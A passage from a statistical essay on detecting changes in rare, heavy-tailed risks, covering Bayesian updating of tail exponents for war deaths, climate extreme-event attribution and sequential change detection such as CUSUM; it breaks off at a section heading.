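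Finally, small events can substitute for large ones only if safeguards affect both in the same way. Suppose the exponent is 1 and researchers lower the threshold tenfold, so that nine-tenths of their events are small. If a new safeguard then doubles the exponent only above the old threshold, the estimate from all the events rises from 1 to just 1.05. Researchers would need about 6,000 events in each period to detect that change, including roughly 600 large ones. A test on the large events alone would need only 33 in each period.

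## What does Bayesian updating add when events are few?

Bayesian updating gives a probability that the tail exponent has changed, however short the record. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what someone believes about the exponent before seeing the data, and revises it with each event. People can act on that probability long before a test reaches significance, but when events are few, it depends heavily on the prior.

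### Updating the exponent and the rate

A convenient prior for the exponent is the Gamma distribution, written Gamma(k, s). Its density is proportional to a^(k−1) × e^(−sa), and its mean is k/s. The likelihood of n exceedances whose log-excesses add up to S is a^n × e^(−aS). Multiplying the two gives another Gamma distribution:

Gamma(k, s) becomes Gamma(k + n, s + S)

The prior therefore has the same effect as k extra exceedances with a total log-excess of s. *The Pareto-Gamma Mixture* (McNulty, 2021) proves this result for use in reinsurance. McNulty's company had compared large losses across its clients and found that the clients' tail exponents roughly followed a Gamma distribution. That distribution is a good source for a prior because it lets the estimate for a client with few losses draw on the other clients' losses.

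The yearly rate is updated the same way. A Gamma(j, t) prior becomes Gamma(j + n, t + T) after n exceedances in T years. Ten more years without a war above the threshold would lower the estimated rate of such wars from 0.28 a year to 0.27 and leave the estimated exponent unchanged.

Quiet years can change the estimate of the exponent only if the model links the exponent to the rate of exceedances. Suppose the world is either in a violent regime, with 0.28 exceedances a year and an exponent of 0.45, or in a calm one, with half as many exceedances and an exponent of 0.93. If the two are equally likely at first, ten years without an exceedance raise the probability of the calm regime to 80%. The chance that the next exceedance is as deadly as the Second World War then falls from 1.6% to 0.7%, entirely because the model assumes that frequency and severity change together.

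### Why uncertainty raises the estimated risk

To predict the next event, average the power law over all the exponents that remain plausible. This gives

P(X > M × threshold) = ((s + S) / (s + S + ln M))^(k + n)

The severity of the Second World War was about 2,356 times the threshold, so ln M is 7.76. The table gives the chance that an event above the threshold is at least that severe when the estimated exponent is 0.53.

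| Exceedances observed | Point estimate only | Negligible prior | Prior worth five events with an exponent of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 51 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

With five events, the standard error of the exponent is 0.24, and accounting for this uncertainty triples the estimated risk. The risk is 1.6% at the estimated exponent, about 10% if the exponent is one standard error lower, and about 0.3% if it is one standard error higher. The average of the last two is about 5%.

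The higher figure of 5.0% can be derived without a prior, because a new log-excess divided by the average of n earlier ones follows an F distribution with 2 and 2n degrees of freedom. But an informative prior can undo the increase. In the last column, a prior equivalent to five imaginary events with a lighter tail lowers the figure for five real events to 1.4%.

The same correction shrinks the apparent decline in the severity of war. After allowing for uncertainty in Hjort's exponents, the chance that a war above the threshold matches the Second World War is 3.5% before 1965 and 0.3% after, a fall by a factor of about 12. The point estimates give a factor of about 40. The correction raises the later probability more because that estimate is based on only 14 wars.

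The formula fails for the very largest events. Using all 51 wars, it gives each new exceedance a 0.1% chance of causing more than 7 billion battle deaths. McNulty also shows that the predicted mean is infinite however many events the record contains, because exponents of 1 or less always have some probability. Any calculation of expected harm therefore needs a maximum loss.

An analysis that neglects uncertainty can miss a serious risk. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that simple methods gave no particular cause for concern about Venezuelan rainfall before the storm of December 1999. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* argues that the storm was extreme but not implausible given the earlier record, once the analysis allows for uncertainty about the model and its predictions. Both studies came after the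 storm, so they can't show that anyone would have chosen the better model beforehand.

### Allowing for a break

So far the exponent has been constant. To allow for a change, give a break some prior probability and compare how well each model predicts the new events. Under a Gamma(k, s) prior, the probability density of n log-excesses with total S is

m(n, S) = s^k × Γ(k + n) / (Γ(k) × (s + S)^(k + n))

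where Γ is the gamma function. The ratio of this density under two models is called the Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds of a break by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds.

Suppose the posterior after 50 events is Gamma(50, 100), with a mean exponent of 0.5. The next ten events have an average log-excess of 1, so the estimate from those events alone would be an exponent of 1. If the model assumes a constant exponent, the posterior becomes Gamma(60, 110), and its mean rises only to 0.55.

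If the exponent changed just before the ten events, the old record no longer applies and the new exponent needs its own prior. A Gamma(2, 4) prior also has a mean of 0.5 but has only as much weight as two events. The ten new events update it to Gamma(12, 14), with a mean of 0.86.

The Bayes factor in favour of a break is 1.5, which is weak evidence. The F test would not reject a constant exponent either (p ≈ 0.08). The table shows how the conclusion depends on the prior chance of a break. An "extreme event" is one that exceeds 2,356 times the threshold.

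| Prior chance of a break | Updated chance of a break | Expected exponent after the ten events | Chance that the next exceedance is extreme, before the ten events | The same chance after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.55 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.59 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.73 | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 93% | 0.84 | 10.6% | 0.6% |

Ten events barely change the estimated probability that there was a break. A prior of 10% rises to 14%, and a prior of 90% rises to 93%. If the ten events took 35 years, a prior of 10% corresponds to a break chance of about 0.3% a year, and a prior of 50% to about 2% a year. We can't tell from two centuries of wars which of these rates is closer to the truth.

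The possibility of a break also raises the estimated risk before any new events arrive, even though the expected exponent is still 0.5. After a break the exponent could take any value, and very low exponents make extreme events much more likely. The ten mild events then lower the estimate more than they would in a model without breaks.

### The 1965 split again

Bayesian methods can give two very different-looking answers for Hjort's split of the wars at 1965. With negligible priors on both exponents, the probability that the later exponent was higher is 98%, which is one minus half the F test's p-value. Cunen and Hjort favour confidence distributions, which combine the confidence intervals at every level into a single curve and give the same 98% without a prior. But the 98% applies only to the direction of the change, assuming that the exponent did change in 1965.

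The probability that the exponent changed at all is lower. With a Gamma(1, 2) prior on each exponent, the Bayes factor for a change in 1965 is 2.4, which raises a 50% prior probability of a change to 70%. With the much vaguer Gamma(0.1, 0.2), the Bayes factor is 0.6 and the probability falls to 38%. The vaguer prior puts 45% of its probability on exponents below 0.001. The model with a break applies that prior to two exponents instead of one, so it is penalized more. The choice of prior can therefore determine whether there seems to have been a change, even when it hardly affects the estimated exponent.

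These figures also treat the date of the change as known. If the date is uncertain, the Bayes factor is an average over all the candidate dates, weighted by their prior probabilities. With the Gamma(1, 2) prior, the Bayes factor is 2.4 for a change just after the Vietnam War began, 0.8 for one just before that war, and 0.4 for one just before the Korean War. Including dates with lower Bayes factors reduces the average, much as searching for the date raises the critical value of an ordinary test.

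Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025) use this kind of calculation in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* to find a credible set, the smallest set of dates that contains, say, 95% of the probability. Their models cover changes in means and variances, but the same steps work for log-excesses. They point out that most Bayesian methods report only a separate probability for each date, which makes it hard to see how uncertain the date of the change is.

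### Updating as events arrive

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, extend the idea to breaks at any time. Their algorithm tracks the "run length", the time since the last break, and keeps a separate posterior for every possible run length, based only on the data since that break.

When a new observation arrives, the algorithm gives more weight to the run lengths that predicted it well. It then allows for a constant probability h that a run breaks and a new one starts from the prior. It predicts the next observation by averaging over all the run lengths.

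"Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection" applies its algorithm to the frequency of coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. It uses a Gamma(1, 1) prior for the weekly rate and assumes one break every 1,000 weeks on average, or about every 19 years. The same algorithm could track a tail exponent by using log-excesses instead of weekly counts.

The choice of h matters most when breaks are rare. *BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to images, recommends basing the break probability on knowledge of what causes breaks and using a constant only when there is no such knowledge. The algorithm assumes that the exponent after a break is unrelated to the one before it. If real changes are usually modest, the algorithm discards useful information from the earlier record.

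### How probable is a decline in war?

van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, put the probability that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1946 at 0.66 or more. The data cover 570 wars within and between states from 1816 to 2007. For each possible break year and each war size, van Weezel used the earlier wars to form a prior for the share of wars that reach that size, and then updated it with the later wars. The "probability of decline" is how often a random draw from the updated distribution is lower than a draw from the prior, averaged over the war sizes.

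The result holds only for deaths relative to world population. With raw death tolls, the average never exceeds 0.37. One of the nine sizes in that average is 1,000 deaths, the minimum for a war to be included in the data, so the probability of decline at that size is always zero. Leaving it out would raise the peak to about 0.42, which still does not favour a decline.

The method also understates any change, because the updated distribution still includes the earlier wars. Suppose 30 of 300 wars before a break were large, and 14 of 270 after it. Van Weezel's method would give a probability of decline of about 87%, while comparing the two periods directly would give about 98%. The method measures only the share of wars that are large, so it does not detect a fall in the number of wars, which also affects the risk of dying in battle.

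Spagat and colleagues put a Gamma prior on the yearly rate of conventional wars. The probability of a decline after 1950 was 0.91 when they centred the prior on the rate from 1800 to 1950, and 0.79 when they centred it on the rate from 1900 to 1950. For wars that killed more than about 30,000 soldiers, the evidence is ambiguous and sometimes leans against a decline.

They too compare draws from the updated distribution with draws from the prior, so their figures depend on how wide they made the prior. Comparing the rates before and after 1950 directly, with priors that have negligible influence, gives a probability of decline above 99.9% against the longer baseline and about 90% against the shorter one. Neither calculation accounts for the choice of 1950 as the dividing date.

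Priors can also describe the date of a break. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) penalises change points more heavily the further they are from 1914 and 1939, the years the World Wars began. With this prior, its algorithm finds breaks in 1913 and 1946 and no longer finds several others. The prior adds little independent evidence, since the World Wars are obvious candidates only because of their death tolls, which are also the data. The algorithm reports a single best set of dates without probabilities, and it models death tolls with a distribution whose tail is much lighter than a power law.

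### Acting before a test rejects

Mann, Lloyd and Oreskes, in *Assessing climate change impacts on extreme weather events*, object to assuming that climate change has no influence until a test rejects that assumption. They argue that Bayesian methods would produce more accurate forecasts and alert decision-makers to harm as it unfolds. Some climate scientists thought such proposals would weaken standards. *Climate Change Attribution* (2018) replies that neither approach is right in every context, because underestimating harm is sometimes more dangerous for society than overestimating it.

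Suppose a company has one accident a year that costs more than $1 million, and its long record gives a tail exponent of 1. No accident can cost more than $10 billion. The company then changes its equipment, and engineers think there is a 10% chance that the exponent has fallen to 0.5. The average accident would cost $10 million with the old exponent and $199 million with the new one. A safeguard that halves the cost of every accident would cost $15 million a year.

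Before any new accidents, the safeguard would save an expected $14.5 million a year, slightly less than it costs. The next five accidents have an average log-excess of 1.6. Even a one-sided test for a heavier tail gives a p-value of 0.10, so it does not reject the old exponent. But the probability of the lower exponent has risen from 10% to 16%, and the expected saving is now $20 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs.

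Waiting for a statistically significant result would be expensive. The company would need about 16 accidents, or 16 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Each year without the safeguard costs the company a net $84 million if the exponent has fallen, while each year with the safeguard wastes only $10 million if the exponent hasn't fallen.

However, the decision depends on assumptions that five accidents are too few to test. If the engineers had started at 5% instead of 10%, the updated probability would be 8%, and the safeguard would not be worth its cost. It would also not be worth its cost if the largest possible accident cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, because the expected saving would then be only $8 million a year.

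A company that waits for a significant test result has the same problem, because it is in effect treating the old exponent as true in the meantime. The Bayesian calculation at least makes the assumption explicit. The engineers can also report the prior at which the decision changes, which is about 6.4% here. People who disagree about the prior then only have to settle whether it is above or below that figure.

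## How do climate scientists detect changes in extremes?

Climate scientists often detect changes in rare events from records shorter than a century. They can do this because, besides the event records, they know what is driving the change, measure it every year, and can simulate the climate with and without it. But most of the changes they detect are shifts of the whole distribution towards hotter or wetter conditions. A change in the shape of the tail, the closest equivalent of a changed tail exponent, is much harder to show.

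### Time of emergence

The time of emergence is the first year in which a change is large compared with natural variability. Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, require the ratio of signal to noise to exceed a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 2. The signal is the expected warming at a place since a reference period, and the noise is the standard deviation of its temperature from year to year, which they take from simulations of the pre-industrial climate.

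If a place warms steadily, then

years to emergence = chosen ratio × noise / warming per year

The United Kingdom has been warming by about 0.25°C per decade, according to Barnes, Clarke and colleagues in *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves*. If the noise is 0.5°C, the ratio of warming to noise would reach 1 after 20 years and 2 after 40. At a ratio of 2, an average year is as warm as one that used to occur about once in 44 years.

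The date also depends on the region. Temperatures generally vary less from year to year in the tropics than at higher latitudes. In Hawkins and Sutton's main emissions scenario, the ratio passes 2 before 2030 in many tropical regions but only after 2060 in many places further from the equator. For a single region, the dates from the 15 climate models they used differ by 30 to 60 years, because the models simulate different amounts of warming and natural variability. Climate Lab Book's *The signal, the noise & the time of emergence* shows that random fluctuations can also make neighbouring regions emerge more than a decade apart.

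These dates are for average temperature, and Climate Lab Book's *Time of emergence of a warming signal* says they are likely to be very different for rainfall, winds or extremes. Suppose, for example, that two hurricanes a year strike a coast on average, and warming raises that rate by 20%. By the sample-size formula for frequencies, detecting the rise with 80% power would take about 215 years of records before the change and another 215 after it. A change in hurricane damage would probably take longer to detect, because a few storms cause most of the damage.

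A change in the rate of warming is also harder to detect than warming itself. Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming*, divided the globe into 2,592 cells and fitted a curve that can bend up or down to each cell's temperatures. They found at least a 90% probability of acceleration in 13.6% of cells using data from 1970 to 1990, and in 39.7% using data up to the present. The earliest strong signals came from high latitudes. Acceleration in the global average takes longer to detect because it combines these places with others where the signal is weak.

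The early figure is close to what chance would produce. If warming had not accelerated anywhere, roughly 10% of cells would still pass the 90% mark, and about half would pass a 50% mark. In the data to 1990, 46.4% passed the 50% mark, so Bugajski and colleagues overstate the result when they call it widespread weak evidence of acceleration. The latest figure is far above 10%, but their model treats each year's random deviation as independent. This probably makes it overconfident about the oceans, where temperatures can stay high or low for years.

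Telling similar changes apart can take longer than detecting that something has changed. Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) asked how soon observers could tell which of five injection strategies was in use if all five aimed for the same global temperature. They had three simulations of each strategy, all starting in 2035, and trained a classifier on two of each and tested it on the third.

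The classifier could distinguish the strategies after 8 years using global and regional averages of temperature, rainfall and sea ice, and after 14 years using global averages alone. Global temperature by itself never distinguished them, because every strategy held it at the same target. In an earlier study with the same climate model, about five years were enough to tell whether anyone had injected aerosols at all. Petchetti and Visioni's results depend on that one model and on the classifier's settings. Changing a single setting moved the 8-year result to 4 or 14 years.

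### How event attribution works

All of these emergence dates except the one for hurricanes concern averages, which every year of data helps to estimate. Event attribution instead estimates how much climate change has altered the probability of an extreme event like one that has just occurred. The first such study found that human-caused warming had made a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003 more than twice as likely.

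Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a measure of the event, such as the heaviest four-day rainfall in a region each year.
2. Fit an extreme value distribution to the yearly maxima, with a location or scale that depends on global temperature.
3. Calculate the probability of an event at least as large at today's global temperature and at the pre-industrial one. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability ratio.
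4. Repeat the calculation with climate model simulations and combine the results.

The extreme value distribution has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape γ:

P(yearly maximum > x) = 1 − exp(−[1 + γ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/γ))

The location measures how large a typical yearly maximum is, and the scale measures how much the maxima vary. The shape is the extreme value index, γ. If γ is positive, the far tail is close to a power law with tail exponent a = 1/γ. A negative γ means there is a largest possible value and no tail exponent.

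For heat, researchers usually assume the location parameter rises linearly with global temperature. For rainfall, they often multiply both the location and scale parameters by e^(αg), where g is the global temperature and α is the rate of increase. They usually keep the shape parameter fixed in both cases.

Haufs and colleagues apply the procedure to Storm Boris, which caused severe floods in central Europe in September 2024 and killed at least 27 people. They also simulate records with γ = 0.1, μ = 10, σ = 2 and α = 0.1, which are close to their estimates for the storm. On the same scale, the storm's rainfall was 28.1. Relative to the 1951–1980 average, the global temperature g is 1.13°C today and was −0.17°C in the pre-industrial climate. The formula then gives an event this large a chance of about 1 in 280 each year today and 1 in 710 in the pre-industrial climate, with a probability ratio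 of about 2.6.

The real observations can't establish such a ratio on their own. The two rainfall datasets cover 70 and 74 years, and each way of combining them gives a confidence interval consistent with no change. The second dataset adds little because both describe mostly the same rain. In 39% of the simulated records, observations alone couldn't even set an upper limit on the ratio.

Climate models supply the missing precision. Haufs and colleagues used ten of them, some with several simulations, and compared ways of combining the models with the observations. The table shows how three of these methods performed on 1,000 simulated records. For easier comparison, it presents each method's average interval width as an interval centred on the true ratio of 2.6.

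| Method | Typical 95% interval for the ratio | Intervals that contained the true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.5 to 12 | 100% |
| Corrected version of the standard method | 1.8 to 3.7 | 92% |
| Combining the fitted parameters before calculating the ratio | 1.7 to 3.9 | 94% |

The standard method is too conservative, because its intervals stay wide even when many models give similar results. For the actual storm, its interval includes no change, while the other two methods show a significant increase in probability.

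All three methods assume that the models' errors cancel out on average. If the models share an error, adding more models narrows the interval without making it more accurate. Simulations of heat show signs of shared errors. According to World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave*, climate change made the heatwave of January 2026 about five times as likely. But the models systematically showed smaller changes than the observations, so the true ratio is probably higher.

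Estimates for the British heatwaves of May and June 2026 show a similar gap. Barnes and colleagues estimate that peak temperatures would have been 3–4°C lower without human-caused warming. In their climate models, warming made such heatwaves 3 to 7 times as likely but only 1.4–1.8°C hotter. They consider the model results conservative, partly because the simulated changes end before 2026.

The ratio also depends on what researchers hold fixed. *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* (2026) reports a ratio of about 10 for the summers of both 2006 and 2007 when the calculation considers only temperature, and so covers any summer that hot. When the calculation is limited to summers that hot with the same weather patterns and prior conditions, the ratio for 2007 rises to about 100, while the uncertainty interval for 2006 includes 1, meaning no change.

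Attribution studies also cover a selected group of events, because researchers tend to study those that caused serious harm. Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025, hitting poorest hardest* reports that climate change had made 17 of the 22 events studied in depth in 2025 more likely or more severe, but this doesn't mean that 77% of all extremes have changed.

### A shifted distribution or a different tail?

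In the Storm Boris example, climate change makes every yearly maximum about 14% larger without changing the shape of the distribution, and this makes the storm 2.6 times as likely. A change in shape could have the same effect. If the location and scale had stayed at their pre-industrial values, the shape parameter γ would have had to rise from 0.10 to about 0.17, lowering the tail exponent from 10 to about 6.

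The change in shape would take far more data to detect than the 14% increase. If the increase had happened all at once, about 40 years of yearly maxima before and after it would give an 80% chance of detecting it. By a rough calculation, detecting the change in shape would take around 2,000 years on each side, because the shape depends mainly on the few largest maxima, while every maximum helps to locate the distribution. Real warming is gradual, so even the increase takes more than 40 years on each side to detect.

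Assuming the shape is fixed therefore makes attribution possible with short records, but the usual confidence intervals don't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. An error would matter most for the largest events.

In *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe*, Meurer, Buschow and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tail had changed in ways other than shifting. They reduced each summer day from 1940 to 2025 to a single index of how extreme and widespread the heat was in northern, central or southern Europe. They compared how well simulations with and without human influence explained the record.

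With a fixed threshold, the evidence for human influence was overwhelming. For southern Europe, the record was about 2 × 10^26 times as probable under the simulations with human influence as under those without it. Meurer and colleagues then replaced the fixed threshold with one that rises as the climate warms, so that about 5% of days exceed it in every period. This removes the general shift in temperature and leaves only changes among the days above the threshold. With the rising threshold, most summers gave little evidence for or against human influence.

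The simulations and observations also differed in the tail. In simulations with human influence, the shape parameter fell and became negative in most models after 2010, which would put an upper limit on the index. In the observations for southern Europe, it stayed constant. Over the whole record, the evidence from the moving-threshold model still favoured human influence, but all of it came from before about 1980, when Meurer and colleagues expected no human signal. They conclude that there is no clear change in the tail beyond the general warming. The tail may still have changed, since a change in shape is so hard to detect.

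Even the direction of change in the scale is uncertain. Meurer and colleagues find that it rises in simulations with human influence, while *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) finds that the variability of temperature extremes appears to fall as the world warms. The two studies measure heat differently, so these findings may not conflict.

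Meurer and colleagues also report that, with a fixed threshold and today's knowledge, the evidence for human influence was decisive by 1962 in central Europe and by 1964 in southern Europe. These dates rely on hindsight, because the threshold is the level that 5% of days exceeded over the whole record to 2025. Nobody in 1962 could have set it, even with a modern climate model. Hot later summers raised the threshold, which is partly why the early summers look cool.

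### What makes up for the missing events?

Physical theory predicts which part of the distribution should change and by roughly how much. Air can hold about 7% more moisture per degree of warming, which is a good reason to expect heavier rainfall and to let the distribution's scale grow with temperature. In the Storm Boris example, α = 0.1 corresponds to an increase of about 10% per degree, which is reasonably close to 7%. Theories of war provide no comparable number. Nuclear weapons, for instance, could make great wars less likely through deterrence, or far deadlier if deterrence fails.

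Climate scientists also have a measured driver, global temperature, which traces the expected course of the change, so they don't have to search the record for a break date. Anything else that rose over the same period could produce the same pattern, which is one reason they also use simulations without human influence to identify the cause. War has several candidate drivers. Trade, the number of democracies and nuclear arsenals all grew in the decades after 1945, and 51 large wars are too few to separate their effects. For nuclear accidents, the number of operating reactors is a good measure of exposure but a poor guide to how severe an accident will be.

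Climate models can simulate many more summers than have been observed. Some of the models that Meurer and colleagues used have 50 simulated histories with human influence, which together contain about 4,300 summers, compared with 86 in the observations. Large sets of simulations also help to separate human influence from natural variability. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025) used three climate models with more than 40 runs each for this purpose in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*. But thousands of simulated summers give a precise estimate only of the model's tail, which can differ from the real one, as the disagreement over the shape parameter shows.

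Scientists can at least check climate models against ordinary weather, which they observe every day. Engineers use models of nuclear plants to study near misses, and they can check many parts of these models against recorded equipment failures, but the models leave out how much harm a meltdown causes. A simulation of great wars would be much harder to check because so few great wars have occurred.

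Finally, climate scientists can combine records from many places. If the tail has the same shape across a region, they can estimate it better from 20 weather stations than from one. The 20 stations don't provide 20 times as much information, though, because the same heatwave may affect them all. Pooling would add little for wars and nuclear accidents, because the existing lists already combine events from around the world.

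## What if conditions change again before the change is detected?

Global warming pushes temperatures in the same direction for decades, so climate scientists can wait for evidence to build up. Other changes may not last that long. Researchers can detect a new tail exponent only if enough events happen under the new conditions before those conditions change again. For large interstate wars, the wait would be about 53 years if the exponent has halved and 85 years if it has doubled, according to a standard formula.

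### Watching events arrive

Most of the tests described so far use a finished record, but someone monitoring a hazard has to decide after each event whether to raise an alarm. A more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but also produces more false alarms.

The best-known rule for this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page proposed in 1954. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe how it works. Each event gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that event is under the new conditions than under the old ones. If the exponent changes from a0 to a1, an event with log-excess y scores

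ln(a1/a0) − (a1 − a0) × y

The rule adds up the scores and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that a long uneventful history can't hide a recent change. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed level.

Suppose the exponent for wars is 0.53 and we want to detect whether it has halved. A war at the threshold of 7,061 deaths then lowers the total by 0.69, and only wars with more than about 97,000 deaths raise it. A war as deadly as the Second World War adds 1.4. If the alarm level is 4.6 and the total is at zero, a single war would have to kill more people than are alive to set off the alarm.

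### How long the alarm takes

Let A be the average number of events between false alarms when nothing has changed. Let D be the average score of an event after the change. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how quickly evidence for the change accumulates. Lorden proved in 1971 that when A is large, the shortest achievable delay is about

ln(A) / D events

and that CUSUM achieves it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: keeping false alarms this rare takes ln(A) units of evidence, and each event supplies D units on average.

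Lorden defined detection delay as the average delay under the least favourable history before the change. Pollak later averaged over possible histories instead, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same lower limit for delay under Pollak's definition.

For a power law, D follows directly from the score. After the change, the average log-excess is 1/a1. Putting that in place of y gives

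D = ln(a1/a0) + a0/a1 − 1

The table uses A = 100, which for wars above the threshold means one false alarm every 355 years.

| Change in the exponent | D | Delay in events | Delay in years for wars (0.28 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.307 | 15 | 53 |
| Doubles | 0.193 | 24 | 85 |
| Falls by a factor of 1.5 | 0.095 | 49 | 173 |
| Rises by a factor of 1.5 | 0.072 | 64 | 227 |

A shift to a heavier tail is quicker to detect than a shift to a lighter one, because a single enormous event is strong evidence of a heavier tail and no single small event is comparable evidence of a lighter one. Including the smaller wars on Clauset's list would cut the 53 years to 29, but those wars don't fit the power law.

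The formula is accurate only for very large A, and with A = 100 it overestimates the delay before detection. Even a cruder rule, which raises an alarm whenever an event is in the top 1% of the old distribution, is faster than the 15 events in the table. It gives one false alarm per 100 events, and if the exponent has halved, 10% of events reach that size, so the alarm comes after 10 events on average. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM rule tuned to the same false alarm rate would take about 8 events, or 29 years of wars. The table's 15 events are close to the delay under CUSUM when the alarm level is ln(A), or 4.6, but that level gives a false alarm only about once in 1,300 events, instead of the intended once in 100.

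### Why real delays are longer

All these delays assume that the monitor knows both exponents, but in practice nobody knows the new one in advance. Lorden's solution was to score the recent events under every plausible new exponent and use the best score. Testing more exponents creates more chances of a false alarm, so the alarm level has to rise. If the monitor looks for any change at least as large as a halving or doubling, Lorden's guarantee for A = 100 requires a level of about 8.4. The delay then rises from 15 events to 27 for a halved exponent, and from 24 to 44 for a doubled one. Bartroff and Tartakovsky say that this guarantee is usually much too cautious, so the actual increase in delay should be smaller.

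The old exponent also has to be estimated, usually from a baseline period in which nothing is assumed to have changed. *Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) states this assumption explicitly and proposes a way to check it. With a baseline of 15 events, the estimated exponent is at least 39% too high about one time in eight. The CUSUM total for a halved exponent then no longer tends to fall between large events, so false alarms become frequent.

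A late change can be harder to detect than an early one. Bastian and Kutta (2025), in *TWIN*, point out that with some common methods, the detection delay grows in proportion to how long monitoring ran before the change. Their method compares the oldest data with the newest and largely avoids this problem.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study changes in an average when a small share of the observations may be arbitrarily wrong. They show that no method can reliably detect a change below a certain size, however much data arrives afterwards. That minimum size depends on the share of bad data and the number of observations before the change. Log-excesses meet the paper's conditions, so the result applies to tail exponents estimated from unreliable death tolls.

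### Delay and regime lifetime

If the new regime is temporary, an alarm is possible in time only if

events per year × regime lifetime in years > delay in events

*Sampling Constrained Asynchronous Communication* (Chandar and Tchamkerten, 2015) proves a similar result for brief changes in a long signal. The shortest change a detector can reliably find lasts about ln(A)/D observations, where A is now the number of moments when the change might begin. If the change is shorter, the detector will have either frequent false alarms or an enormous delay.

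Astronomers face a similar limit. *On Detecting Transient Phenomena* (2013) notes that a telescope that records once a second can't easily detect pulses lasting milliseconds. Astronomers can build a faster instrument, but disaster researchers can't collect new data faster than disasters occur.

Narrowly meeting the condition doesn't make the alarm dependable. The delay is an average, so when a regime lasts exactly that long, the alarm comes before it ends only somewhat more than half the time. For short regimes, a high probability of an alarm before the regime ends is a better goal than a short average delay. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, analyse this goal and count any later alarm as a miss. If only the first event after the change counts, the best rule ignores all earlier events and raises an alarm if the latest one is extreme enough. For a halved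 exponent and A = 100, this is the top-1% rule, and it succeeds 10% of the time. Applied to each of five events, it succeeds 41% of the time.

Changes are even harder to detect in a series of short regimes, because each regime is also the baseline for the next. By the sample-size formula, a baseline of 15 events is slightly too short to detect a halved or doubled exponent with 80% power, however long the next regime lasts. If two successive regimes are equally long, each needs about 33 events to reach that power, or nearly 120 years of wars.

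Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, designed a version of CUSUM for changes that pass through several temporary phases of unknown length before conditions settle. They proved that it is close to the best possible when A and the phase lengths both become very large, which is only weak evidence that it works well when phases are short.

Events within a single war are much more frequent than wars, but conditions during a war also change faster. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* tracks the sizes of deadly events during two recent wars. Most estimated tail exponents are between 1.5 and 2.5, and they fall temporarily when violence is more severe. Detecting a fall from 2.5 to 1.5 would take about 30 events above the threshold, according to the delay formula. By its own account, the study has relatively few events and weak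 statistical support, and known events in the wars influenced its choice of periods. We therefore can't tell from it whether someone watching at the time would have detected the falls before they ended.

### When the exponent drifts

Conditions can also change continuously, so that there is no new regime to wait for. Suppose ln(a) changes by b each year and λ exceedances occur each year. After T years there are λT events. Each one provides an estimate of ln(a) with a variance of about 1, and a straight line fitted through them has a slope with variance 12/(λT³). For 80% power, b must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, which gives

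T = (94 / (λb²))^(1/3) years

| Events per year, λ | Yearly change in ln(a), b | Years to detect | Factor by which a has changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.02 | 94 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Because of the cube root, ten times as many events shorten the wait by only a little more than half. Faster drift takes fewer years to detect, but the exponent has moved further by then. With five events a year and b = 0.2, an exponent falling from 1 would be about 0.21 when the test reached 80% power.

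The formula also assumes that drift continues in one direction at a steady pace from a known starting date. If the exponent fell for four years and then rose for four, a straight line fitted to all eight years would show almost no trend.

### The harm during the wait

Each event that contributes evidence also does harm, and heavy tails make the total harm hard to limit. If severities have an exponent of 0.53, the largest of 33 events is typically about 730 times the threshold, which for wars is about 5 million battle deaths.

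Waiting to detect a change is far more dangerous if the tail has become heavier than if it has become lighter. If the exponent for wars halved to 0.265, the largest of the next 15 wars would typically cause about 190 million battle deaths, or 27,000 times the threshold. The top-1% rule would usually be triggered sooner, but only by a war with at least 42 million battle deaths. If the exponent instead doubled, the largest of the next 24 wars would typically cause about 140,000 battle deaths.

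This is a strong reason not to wait for an alarm before taking precautions against a heavier tail. Waiting for an alarm is more reasonable when deciding whether to relax precautions after an apparent improvement, because the only drawback of a long wait is having to continue them.

### Airliners and reactors

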